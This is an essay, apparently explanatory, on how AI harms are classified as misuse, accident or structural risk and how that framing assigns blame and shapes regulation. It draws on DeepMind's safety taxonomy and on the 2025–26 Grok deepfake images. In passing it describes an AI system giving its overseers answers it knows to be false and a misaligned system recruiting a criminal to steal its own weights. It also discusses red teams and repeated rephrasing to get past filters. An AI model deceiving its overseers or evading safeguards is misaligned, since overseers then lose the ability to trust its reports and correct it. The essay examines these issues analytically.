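# Misuse or accident: how the framing of AI harms assigns blame and shapes regulation

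## What misuse, accident and structural risk mean

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by how they come about. In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend, as when a fraudster clones a voice to ask a family for money. An accident is harm that neither the system's makers nor its users wanted, such as a crash after a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural risk comes from incentives, competition or the wider environment, and it would remain even if any one actor behaved differently. For example, if every company in a market cuts its safety tests short because a rival might release first, one company could restore its tests without easing the pressure on the rest.

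These categories matter because they affect how people respond to a harm. An official will tend to look for an offender if they consider the harm misuse, and for a defect if they consider it an accident. Critics think both habits place too little responsibility on companies, because "misuse" implies that the customer is to blame and many people take "accident" to mean that nobody was at fault. Defenders reply that a fraudster and a faulty brake need different treatment, and that regulators need words for the difference. People disagree about whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame, and the definition above doesn't settle the question.

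Three parties recur in these arguments. The developer builds a model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates it. A firm that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both developer and deployer, while a hospital that buys access to the model for a booking assistant is only a deployer. Definitions vary slightly between texts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI systems as a developer, which could include the hospital's software contractor.

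A deployment choice is a decision by a developer or deployer about release, access, default settings, safeguards or testing conditions. The last cause is the final human act or system failure before a harm. Much of the disagreement over "misuse" and "accident" is about how far back from the last cause one should look, to the earlier decisions that made the harm possible.

### Four senses of "responsible"

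"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the senses of "responsibility" decades ago, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, builds on his list. Discussions of AI harms need to distinguish four things: having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation, and having a duty to prevent the next one.

A party can cause a harm without being to blame for it. A courier who unknowingly delivers a parcel bomb is among the causes of the explosion but deserves no blame. Blame also requires something such as intent or negligence. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable party would have taken against a foreseeable harm.

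Compensation is part of legal liability, which also includes punishment and court orders. Someone can owe compensation without being to blame, as when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee did. The literature disagrees on whether someone can be liable without having helped cause the harm. *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, whereas *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causation as a necessary condition of legal liability. The difference matters for a company whose customer does the harm, because on the stricter view somebody must first show that the company contributed to it.

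The duty to prevent the next harm falls under what Hart's followers call role responsibility, the tasks and obligations that come with a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harms in military teams of humans and AI, expresses it with a plain question from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" The words in brackets extend the question to present duties, which someone can have without having done anything wrong before.

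An AI system can be responsible in only some of these senses. It can be a cause and have tasks, but under the framework of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, it cannot have moral or legal duties because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. "The chatbot did it" may therefore correctly identify a cause without establishing who has to pay or fix the product.

Ordinary judgments of responsibility are messier. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes a study of bail decisions in which participants assigned more tasks, authority, power and obligation to humans than to AI programs, but assigned cause, blame, praise and liability to the two about equally. Participants assigned little liability, defined as a duty to compensate, perhaps because they did not think compensation was due in a bail case. Asking people only who is "responsible" will mix these different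 judgments together.

### Where the split came from

The technical use of "accident" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from the "poor design" of AI systems in use. In the paper's model case, a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only a vague one, and the system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect.

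"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where things go wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it too expensive to check the system against it often enough. Even with the right objective, the system may cause harm because of poor training data or because of what it tries out while it learns. The paper's running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. If it gets credit only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way. While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

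This definition of an accident includes fault. It covers poor design, and Amodei and colleagues also count cases in which designers "are not careful about the learning process". The paper that established the term in this field did not use it to mean bad luck, whatever it suggests in everyday speech. But the framework is narrow. All five of its research problems concern how a system learns and what it aims at, and none concerns the decision that the robot was ready to sell. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined three of the five alongside a real-world case for each, looking for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

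An accident can happen without a malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for unintended harm, including harm from a system that carries out its assigned task effectively but produces consequences its designers tried to avoid.

Two years after the cleaning-robot paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) took up the other half of the split, misuse. The report, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford, loosely defined malicious use as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It distinguished its subject, intentional use for harmful ends, from the unintended harm studied in AI safety research. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. At this stage the split between accident and misuse looks more like a division of labour between research programmes than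 a theory of who deserves blame.

The 2018 report also focuses less on the attacker than its title suggests. One of its four main recommendations is that policymakers work with technical researchers. Another is that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence their priorities and contact the relevant people when harmful applications are foreseeable. People who have attacked nobody therefore have a duty to prevent attacks, even though the attacker gets the blame. The vocabulary was also still unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues called algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse, where most later writers would call it an accident or a malfunction.

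*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) deliberately excludes some threats, such as mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups with no malicious intent. It treats such threats as real and urgent but beyond its scope. A year later, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called threats of this kind "structural".

### The categories in 2026

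The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a threefold division that descends recognisably from these papers.

| Category | Meaning in the report's glossary | Risks under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
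| Malfunction | Failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended | Unreliable output; loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control |
| Systemic risk | Risk from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society | Effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and their own chapters show this. The section on manipulation, which is classed under malicious use, also covers companion apps and other products that developers have optimised to keep people engaged. According to several studies, these products can foster dependence or encourage users to take dangerous actions, which can happen without a malicious user. It is also hard to call this a malfunction if the product holds people's attention as its maker intended. "Malfunction" is narrower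 here than "accident", which only requires that nobody wanted the harm.

"Systemic" and "structural" do not match exactly either. The systemic risks in the report are effects of AI on society. Competition, which gives companies an incentive to sacrifice testing for speed, is outside the three risk categories and appears as a market failure in the chapter on managing risk. That chapter also covers unclear liability. Developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and victims may find it difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

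The EU's AI Act can also cause confusion because it uses "systemic risk" for risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact. A terrorist's use of a powerful model to design a pathogen could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use under the report's definition.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), divides risks by who or what "bears primary responsibility": humans in misuse, the AI system in misalignment (where a system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions), and complex interactions in systemic risk. Grey and Segerie want to find the points where somebody could intervene, and causal responsibility is enough for that. But the phrase can also imply accountability, and read that way, it holds an AI system primarily accountable for misalignment, even though the system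 cannot owe anybody anything. Companies that accept known risks for profit have no category of their own. They appear under "indifference", in a list of amplifiers that make every other risk worse, which also includes accidents. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the categories fit imperfectly, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many belonged to no single category.

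### An invented case: the loosened filter

In an invented case, a company trains a model and runs a chatbot on it. The chatbot's filter blocks questions about dangerous mixtures of household chemicals, but it is crude and also blocks many harmless cleaning questions. Users gradually leave for rival chatbots, which have already relaxed their filters, and the company decides to do the same. Its safety staff warn that some dangerous answers will get through, the managers accept this, and usage goes up.

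A month later, a man quarrelling with his neighbour asks the chatbot how to make a gas foul enough to drive her out of her garden. The chatbot gives him instructions, and he follows them. He wants to frighten her without injuring her, but the gas is more toxic than he knows, and she spends two weeks in hospital.

The **misuse** framing holds the man responsible, since he used the chatbot for a harmful end that the company did not intend, chose the target and released the gas. The remedies target him and people like him: prosecution, a closed account, monitoring for similar requests, and perhaps identity checks before the chatbot will discuss chemicals. This framing treats the filter as a barrier he got past, which somewhat overstates its strength, because he only had to ask.

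**As accident.** Neither the company nor the man wanted the neighbour in hospital, and the company would much rather the chatbot had refused. Attention moves to the engineers who adjusted the filter or, in looser talk, to the chatbot. The remedy is technical. The company should build a filter that can tell a cleaning question from a dangerous one, test each change before release, and be ready to reverse it. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what the speaker takes "accident" to mean. Someone who uses the 2016 definition can still ask about poor design, and a lawyer can still ask about negligence, with the safety staff's warning as obvious evidence. Someone who takes the word to mean "bad luck" will ask neither question. It is doubtful that the case is a malfunction in the 2026 glossary's sense, because the filter let through roughly what the managers had agreed to.

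Seen **as structural risk**, the harm comes from a market in which a careful company loses its users. The rivals had loosened their filters first. If this company had kept its own strict, the man could have typed his question into another chatbot, and the neighbour would have been no safer. The remedy has to bind all the companies at once, for instance through a minimum standard for filters or a liability rule that makes loosening them expensive for everybody. This framing names no single party as responsible, so it gives the neighbour no one to claim her hospital costs from.

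All of these descriptions are accurate, but they emphasize different parts of the story, and the four senses of "responsible" can apply to different parties. The man, the company and the competition all contributed causally. The man deserves blame, and the managers may deserve some too. He may have no money to pay compensation. The duty to prevent the next injury falls largely on the company, whatever one thinks of its conduct so far, because nobody else can change its filter. One can consistently call the case misuse, blame the man for all of it, and still insist that the company tighten the filter, but people who hear the word "misuse" may not take that last step.

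None of the three labels fits the managers' decision to deploy the system well. If the harm is called misuse, the decision is background to what a bad user did. If it is called an accident caused by a faulty filter, the decision becomes a mistake, although the managers made it deliberately and despite a warning. If it is called structural, the decision becomes a reaction to market pressure. Critics of the labels start from this decision. Defenders reply that people can use the labels and still examine it, and that negligence law exists to do so.

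The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether calling the neighbour's injury misuse or an accident changes whom people blame, or whether they judge by the facts regardless of the label. The second is whether the labels determine what the law covers, including whether the company must report the incident and whether it can blame the man when the neighbour sues. The third is whether intent is the right dividing line when the man meant to frighten, the company meant to grow, and neither meant to cause the injury.

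## The case for sorting AI harms by intent

Defenders of the split between misuse and accident argue mainly that it helps prevent harm, because the safeguards needed depend on whether anyone will be trying to cause the harm. They also argue that deliberate wrongdoers deserve more blame than careless ones, and that concern about misuse has given developers a good deal of work.

### DeepMind's four areas

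*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Google DeepMind, gives a detailed version of the argument from prevention. It explains how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that at least matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by factors that change the remedy, such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent". Allan Dafoe, one of its co-authors, had helped to name structural risk in 2019.

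| Area | Definition | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
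| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, which no change to one person or system would have prevented | Incentives, culture and the like | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

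Most discussions would count both misalignment and mistakes as accidents. Shah and colleagues separate them by whether the system "knows" about the cause of the harm, and they use that word very broadly. A system knows about a cause if the cause lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. A loan model is therefore misaligned if it rejects more applicants from minority groups because part of it responds to their group, even if nobody involved wishes them harm. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because it had no information about the funeral.

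### Different causes, different remedies

Shah and colleagues want to stop hostile users by blocking their access to dangerous capabilities. The developer first tests whether the model can do severe damage. If it can, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it and reserves the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. The developer also guards the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run the model without its safeguards. A red team, made up of testers who play the attacker, then tries to get past these defenses. Work against misalignment starts with training. The developer looks for better ways to judge the model's outputs, partly with help from other AI systems, and trains the model on more of the situations in which it might behave badly.

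Samuel Albanie, one of the co-authors, gave an example of the difference in an interview with Filan (2025), *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. "Know your customer" checks, like those banks use, treat a person's history in the outside world as evidence of their intent. Developers deciding whether to trust a model have no such history to consult.

A hostile user also changes how much testing is enough. Suppose a filter fails on one in 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous question. A customer who asks the question once will almost certainly get a refusal. An attacker who tries 10,000 phrasings, each with an independent chance of success, has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). A failure rate that would be excellent in an ordinary product is therefore poor when somebody is looking for the failures. Shah and colleagues give the red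 team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers.

The remedies can also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning a system with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. If they are right about current methods, a developer who uses one term for both dangers could reduce the risk of misalignment without noticing that the risk of misuse had grown.

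People outside the AI companies sort risks in much the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional risks with customer checks and stronger security, and unintentional ones with accountability mechanisms and analysis of why systems fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* also treats accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment as separate topics, though it rejects the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI as incoherent.

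### Do the remedies depend on intent?

Much of this argument would hold without reference to intent. Shah and colleagues list monitoring and access control under both misuse and misalignment, and they suggest treating a model that might be misaligned like an untrusted insider. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) goes further and groups malicious and accidental misuse together, because developers can efficiently look for weaknesses and fixes for both at once. In the invented case of the loosened filter, the same refusal would have stopped both the man who wanted to drive out his neighbour and a tired cleaner who wondered whether two products would work better together. Closing the man's account, however, makes sense only if he meant harm.

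Most of the design work depends on whether somebody will try to get past the safeguards. The man meant harm but didn't try to get past them. The filter still has to withstand a bored teenager who tries a thousand phrasings for fun, even if he means no harm. Shah and colleagues use the word "adversary" for their key drivers, which fits this distinction better than "intent", though it is an odd description of a biased loan model.

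Intent clearly distinguishes misuse from other AI harms in the wider literature. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier publications, the risks under malicious use consistently involve intentional human action. For several other kinds of risk, the publications differ on who or what causes the harm and whether it is deliberate. The consistency for malicious use is partly a matter of definition, since hardly anyone would list an unintended harm under "malicious actors".

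The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls DeepMind's four areas "kind of a taxonomy of fault" and objects that fault is an imperfect guide to causes. Shah and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that the areas overlap and leave things out, and that a developer facing a mixed case should take measures from each area involved. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Combining measures works well for planning defences but helps less after the event, when an official or a journalist may have to choose one word for what happened.

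The remedy argument therefore gives developers a good reason to ask, before release, whether anyone will attack the system. It gives much less reason to sort past harms by the intent of the last person involved. It also does not show that the person with the worst intent is the one who has to act, since in DeepMind's own plan for misuse, the developer carries out most of the measures against ill-intentioned users.

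### What DeepMind leaves to others

Shah and colleagues cover only misuse and misalignment that could significantly damage humanity. A self-driving car crash would not qualify, since fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen regularly. They leave out mistakes because standard safety engineering works well without an adversary, and because defences that can stop an attacker should also stop most mistakes. The two exceptions are that an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and that military competition might lead people to deploy AI despite the risks. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a single developer would struggle to create.

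These are sensible limits for a technical research plan, and Mowshowitz defends the company for leaving some problems to others. But somebody still has to deal with those problems, and Shah and colleagues mostly refer to governance and future work without naming anyone. Some of their remedies for mistakes are deployment choices, such as keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and releasing it in stages. The plan covers deployment choices that keep attackers out, but it largely sets aside whether a system is ready for the job its maker wants to sell it for.

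Other harms are hard to place in any of the four areas. Mowshowitz mentions users who ask for something unwise and get it, and users who let an AI system make more and more decisions until they have lost control of their own lives. Albanie acknowledged to Filan that the approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up bit by bit across many actors, perhaps using different developers' systems.

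DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment also depend on the developer's intent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists deliberately creating a harmful system, such as a model for spreading misinformation, as an intentional risk. Such harm is not "against the intent of the developer", so it is neither misuse nor misalignment under DeepMind's definitions. The company that loosened its filter is harder to classify, because its managers did not want anyone hurt but knowingly accepted the risk.

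A taxonomy can include harms for which no one is clearly responsible. *TASRA* (2023) explicitly sorts large-scale risks by accountability, and its first question is whether one identifiable group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm goes under "diffusion of responsibility", a category that records the lack of a clearly responsible party but does not identify one.

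*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US securities regulator. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to social systems, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, had not disclosed the relevant type of risk in one such case, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that the gap exists because social harms fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account. The comparison is only an analogy, because securities law is concerned with what matters to investors, which is a different test from DeepMind's.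 Still, it gives little reason to expect companies to address social harms unprompted.

### Who deserves more blame

Defenders also think it is unfair to treat a wrongdoer and a careless maker alike. A man who releases a toxic gas to frighten his neighbour has done something worse than an engineer who failed to prevent it. Courts consider whether someone acted intentionally, accidentally or negligently, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that they attach different consequences to premeditated acts and unintended mistakes.

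Makers of general tools have another argument for sorting harms by intent. A chatbot that can explain household chemistry is useful to cleaners, parents and teachers. If its maker had to answer for every crime anyone committed with it, the maker's safest policy would be to have it explain no chemistry at all. Shah and colleagues similarly say that many dangerous capabilities also bring benefits, and that they want to block only the misuse.

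It is hard to dispute that the man is more culpable than the managers, but that does not clear the managers of blame. Whether the claim about general tools holds depends on how much the maker can know and control. A knife maker cannot see what a customer is cutting, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot processes every request and can refuse it or quickly tighten its filter. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control, so its responsibility depends more on the decision to publish. Courts have their own rules on when a customer's crime relieves the maker of liability.

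An argument based on degrees of blame also needs more than two categories. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) includes a category for failures that someone caused deliberately but without malice, possibly expecting a milder result. The managers' case is close to this, since they loosened the filter on purpose and presumably hoped that little harm would result.

### Duties that came from fear of misuse

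Framing AI harms as "misuse" has placed burdens on developers as well as users. In *The PPOu Framework*, which presents a method for judging how likely malicious use is, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) note that policymakers and researchers often cite such use as a reason to regulate AI. Some companies have cited it as a reason to control access to their models. Goldstein and Sastry also describe how developers employ red teams to look for dangerous uses before release, so developers take on work before any user has done anything wrong.

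DeepMind's rules show the same pattern. The company published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of protocols for dangerous capabilities, in May 2024, and Shah and colleagues describe the framework as the way it puts its misuse strategy into practice. The rules on misalignment took longer to develop. When the company expanded them in September 2025, it described its previous approach as exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, still gives misuse its own section, which covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons, including chemical and biological ones.

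This is good evidence that misuse can be a reason to demand more of developers, but it doesn't show that they have taken on enough. DeepMind set these duties itself and can change them. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who believe their company wants to ship a product may play down risks or avoid testing for new ones, and that companies could design red-teaming to placate regulators. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can switch to a rival's less secure system.

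The duties also apply only to severe harm, which would exclude the neighbour's two weeks in hospital. A company could spend millions to keep its chatbot from helping with biological weapons and still blame the man who typed the question for an injury like hers.

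## The claim that "misuse" moves responsibility onto users

Critics say that the word "misuse" encourages AI companies to blame users. Calling a harm misuse identifies the user's act as its cause, even when the company also contributed by loosening its chatbot's filter. The word also implies a standard of proper use, which is usually the terms of use that the company wrote. If the problem is that people break those terms, the natural remedy is to catch them and close their accounts, and people stop asking why the chatbot answered.

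Logic doesn't force anyone to take these steps, so the argument needs evidence that people who use the word tend to take them.

### The comparison with climate change

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make a wider version of the argument in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They object to treating AI harms as a matter of each user's morals. Their opening example compares fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video with people who called the climate activist Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles. Maitra and colleagues point out that individual lifestyle choices have a limited effect on the climate, and that arguing about one person's conduct distracts from companies and governments.

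They see the same pattern in how AI companies talk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that his company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". If something then goes wrong, Maitra and colleagues expect people to blame the user's ethics and overlook the system's capabilities and weak safeguards.

The most concrete evidence Maitra and colleagues offer is disclaimers. ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Yet chatbots write confidently, and Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. Replika, a companion app, warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice", but according to the essay the app had no effective age verification. Their complaint is that such warnings, even if sensible,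 leave users to deal with a risk that the company designed.

Maitra and colleagues argue that public debate has limited room for holding both the user and the company responsible. They cite studies of the climate debate in which stories about individual responsibility and stories about the system often excluded each other. They also borrow an example from the scholar Matej Cíbik, who says that campaigns to abolish slavery achieved more structural change than campaigns to free slaves would have, because they directed attention to legislation rather than individual owners. For AI, the essay recommends compensation, product recalls, better design and new laws.

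Most of these examples are not misuse in the usual sense. A student who believes a wrong answer and a teenager who grows attached to a companion app have no harmful purpose. The essay therefore supports a general worry about blaming users better than it supports a claim about the word "misuse".

The climate comparison is also weak at the level of individual users. Someone who decides against making a fake nude of a classmate spares her that harm entirely, while giving up plastic bottles makes almost no difference to the climate. The comparison works better for a whole product, because some of its millions of users will ignore any appeal to restraint, and the company's settings largely determine how much harm they can do with it.

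### Who decides what counts as misuse

A company can forbid something in its rules and still sell a product that does it on request. The social network X has had a rule against non-consensual nudity since 2021, when it was called Twitter, and the rule covers images that put a person's face on someone else's body. SiliconANGLE (2024) described the rule in an August article about criticism of the weak safeguards on the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into X. Anyone who makes a forbidden image breaks such a rule, but the rule does not stop the chatbot from making it. Terms of use can also help a company in court, and OpenAI relied on its terms in its answer to the lawsuit over the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine.

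Some terms of use restate the law, though. Sexual images of children are illegal whatever the terms say, and companies have to tell customers somewhere what they may do. The critics' point is stronger where the law is unclear or doesn't cover a use, because the company then has to decide for itself what to forbid. Even where the law is clear, the company is usually the first to apply it. For example, Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that X said it would suspend accounts that used Grok to undress people in images that X itself considered illegal.

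Defining misuse from the company's point of view can also miss people who have full permission to use the system. The typical misuser in these discussions is an outsider, such as a terrorist who could not develop a biological weapon without help. But the head of an AI company or a government, who may have that permission, might also use AI to seize power or make their rule permanent. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on large-scale AI risks, similarly distinguishes small actors, who are dangerous if AI is widely available, from large actors, who are dangerous if a few people control it.

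The two dangers need different remedies. A developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist's request, or remove dangerous knowledge from its training data. Neither measure does much to stop a chief executive who can order staff to provide a version without refusals. Better computer security keeps thieves out, but it does not constrain someone with authorized access. Outsiders need to know enough about the company's work to notice a plot by a few insiders, and the company needs internal procedures that even its head cannot easily bypass. Refusals can help a little, since they force an executive to go through those procedures to get an unrestricted model.

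A company that is excellent at preventing misuse by its customers may therefore have done very little to prevent misuse by its owners. Harm that the owners intend would not count as misuse under DeepMind's definition. When a company says it is protecting the public from misuse, people should ask which danger it means.

### The Grok images

One test of the critics' argument is a case from the winter of 2025–26 involving Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. Elon Musk founded xAI and also owns X. Grok has its own website and app, as well as an account on X that replies publicly when users address it in a public post.

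In 2025 xAI launched an image generator called Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" that can produce adult content. According to Fortune (2026), Grok apparently began in late December to grant many requests to alter photos that other people had posted. On 6 January 2026 it still responded to requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini". Anyone could see the results on X and share them. Musk had marketed Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards.

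The published counts are partial. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December onwards. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal attire, 81 per cent of those people were women, and 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, so the 53 per cent figure does not measure abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats that figure as a minimum.

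X's first public response was to warn users. At the start of January its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Musk denies knowledge of Grok producing sexualised images of minors* notes that Musk had posted a similar warning. In a 14 January post, which Deccan Herald quotes, he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and makes them only when users ask. Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* gives a longer version, in which he attributed failures to "adversarial hacking" of prompts.

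Grok made the images only on request. Most software also acts only on request, and this does not settle which requests it should refuse. Musk's remark about hacking fits the bikini pictures poorly, because users got those with a plain instruction. However, he was talking about naked images of minors, which may have taken more effort to get.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, whose card details would in theory make them easier to identify if they misused the feature (Fortune, 2026). This is close to what the critics would predict, since the company kept the feature and restricted it to people it could trace. But TechSpot found that the restriction only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the X app, and the standalone Grok app had not changed.

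On 14 January X went further and said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this change to the product applied to paying subscribers too. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries, according to Channels TV (2026). X also promised to block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal, so whether a request was allowed could depend on the user's country.

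X continued to charge for making images through the Grok account. Techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* quotes its explanation that people who tried to "violate the law or our policies" could then "be held accountable". So X presented identifying users as a safeguard even while it was fixing the product.

The fix was incomplete at first. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions a Reuters test in which Grok still produced sexualised images after reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. The reporters had not tricked Grok, so it is hard to attribute that result to hacking.

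### What regulators asked

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties Ofcom is examining. X had to update its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, take steps to keep people from seeing illegal intimate images, and remove such images quickly once it knew about them. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. After X announced its changes, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued the investigation to get answers about "what went wrong".

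These duties all concern the company's conduct. Journalists had been calling the episode "misuse" from the start, including in the Computer Weekly article and a DW caption, but Ofcom still asked about risk assessments. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that the label hides the company's decisions.

Ofcom's powers had a gap, however, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services on which users share content with each other. On 3 February, Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Three days later it became an offence in the UK to create, or ask for, an intimate image of someone without their consent. Someone who asked the Grok app for such an image could now face prosecution, while Ofcom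 could not investigate the company for making it.

This gap comes from how the Act defines the services it covers, so it is weak evidence about the word "misuse", even though it looks like the outcome the critics fear. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could also act. On 3 February it opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers both the development and the deployment of Grok, including whether the companies had put appropriate safeguards in place.

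By 14 October Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* reports that X had meanwhile closed a gap in its age checks that let unverified accounts see pornography. It also reports that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had blocked the standalone service from making images of real people in revealing clothing, and had later stopped people in the UK from making pornographic images with it. Ofcom obtained the changes to the standalone service by talking to the company, without investigating that service.

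The European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In early January it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation. One question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). That question concerns a deployment choice X made before any user typed a request.

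Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with the Act, gives better evidence of design decisions being overlooked. None of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. "Adversarial" fits criminals who try to get images past moderators better than a chatbot that X had put on its own platform and that made such images itself. X seems to have prepared for hostile outsiders and overlooked its own product, although Vergnolle attributes the omission to X choosing too freely which services to include in its reports.

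According to internal documents she cites, two or three people worked on Grok's safety for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She argues that the safeguards were "not missing by accident", because the company had removed them or never built them in order to gain speed, edginess and market value. This is her judgment in an opinion article, published on 3 December while the Commission's investigation was still open. A separate EU ban on AI systems that make such imagery had started to apply the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

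### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

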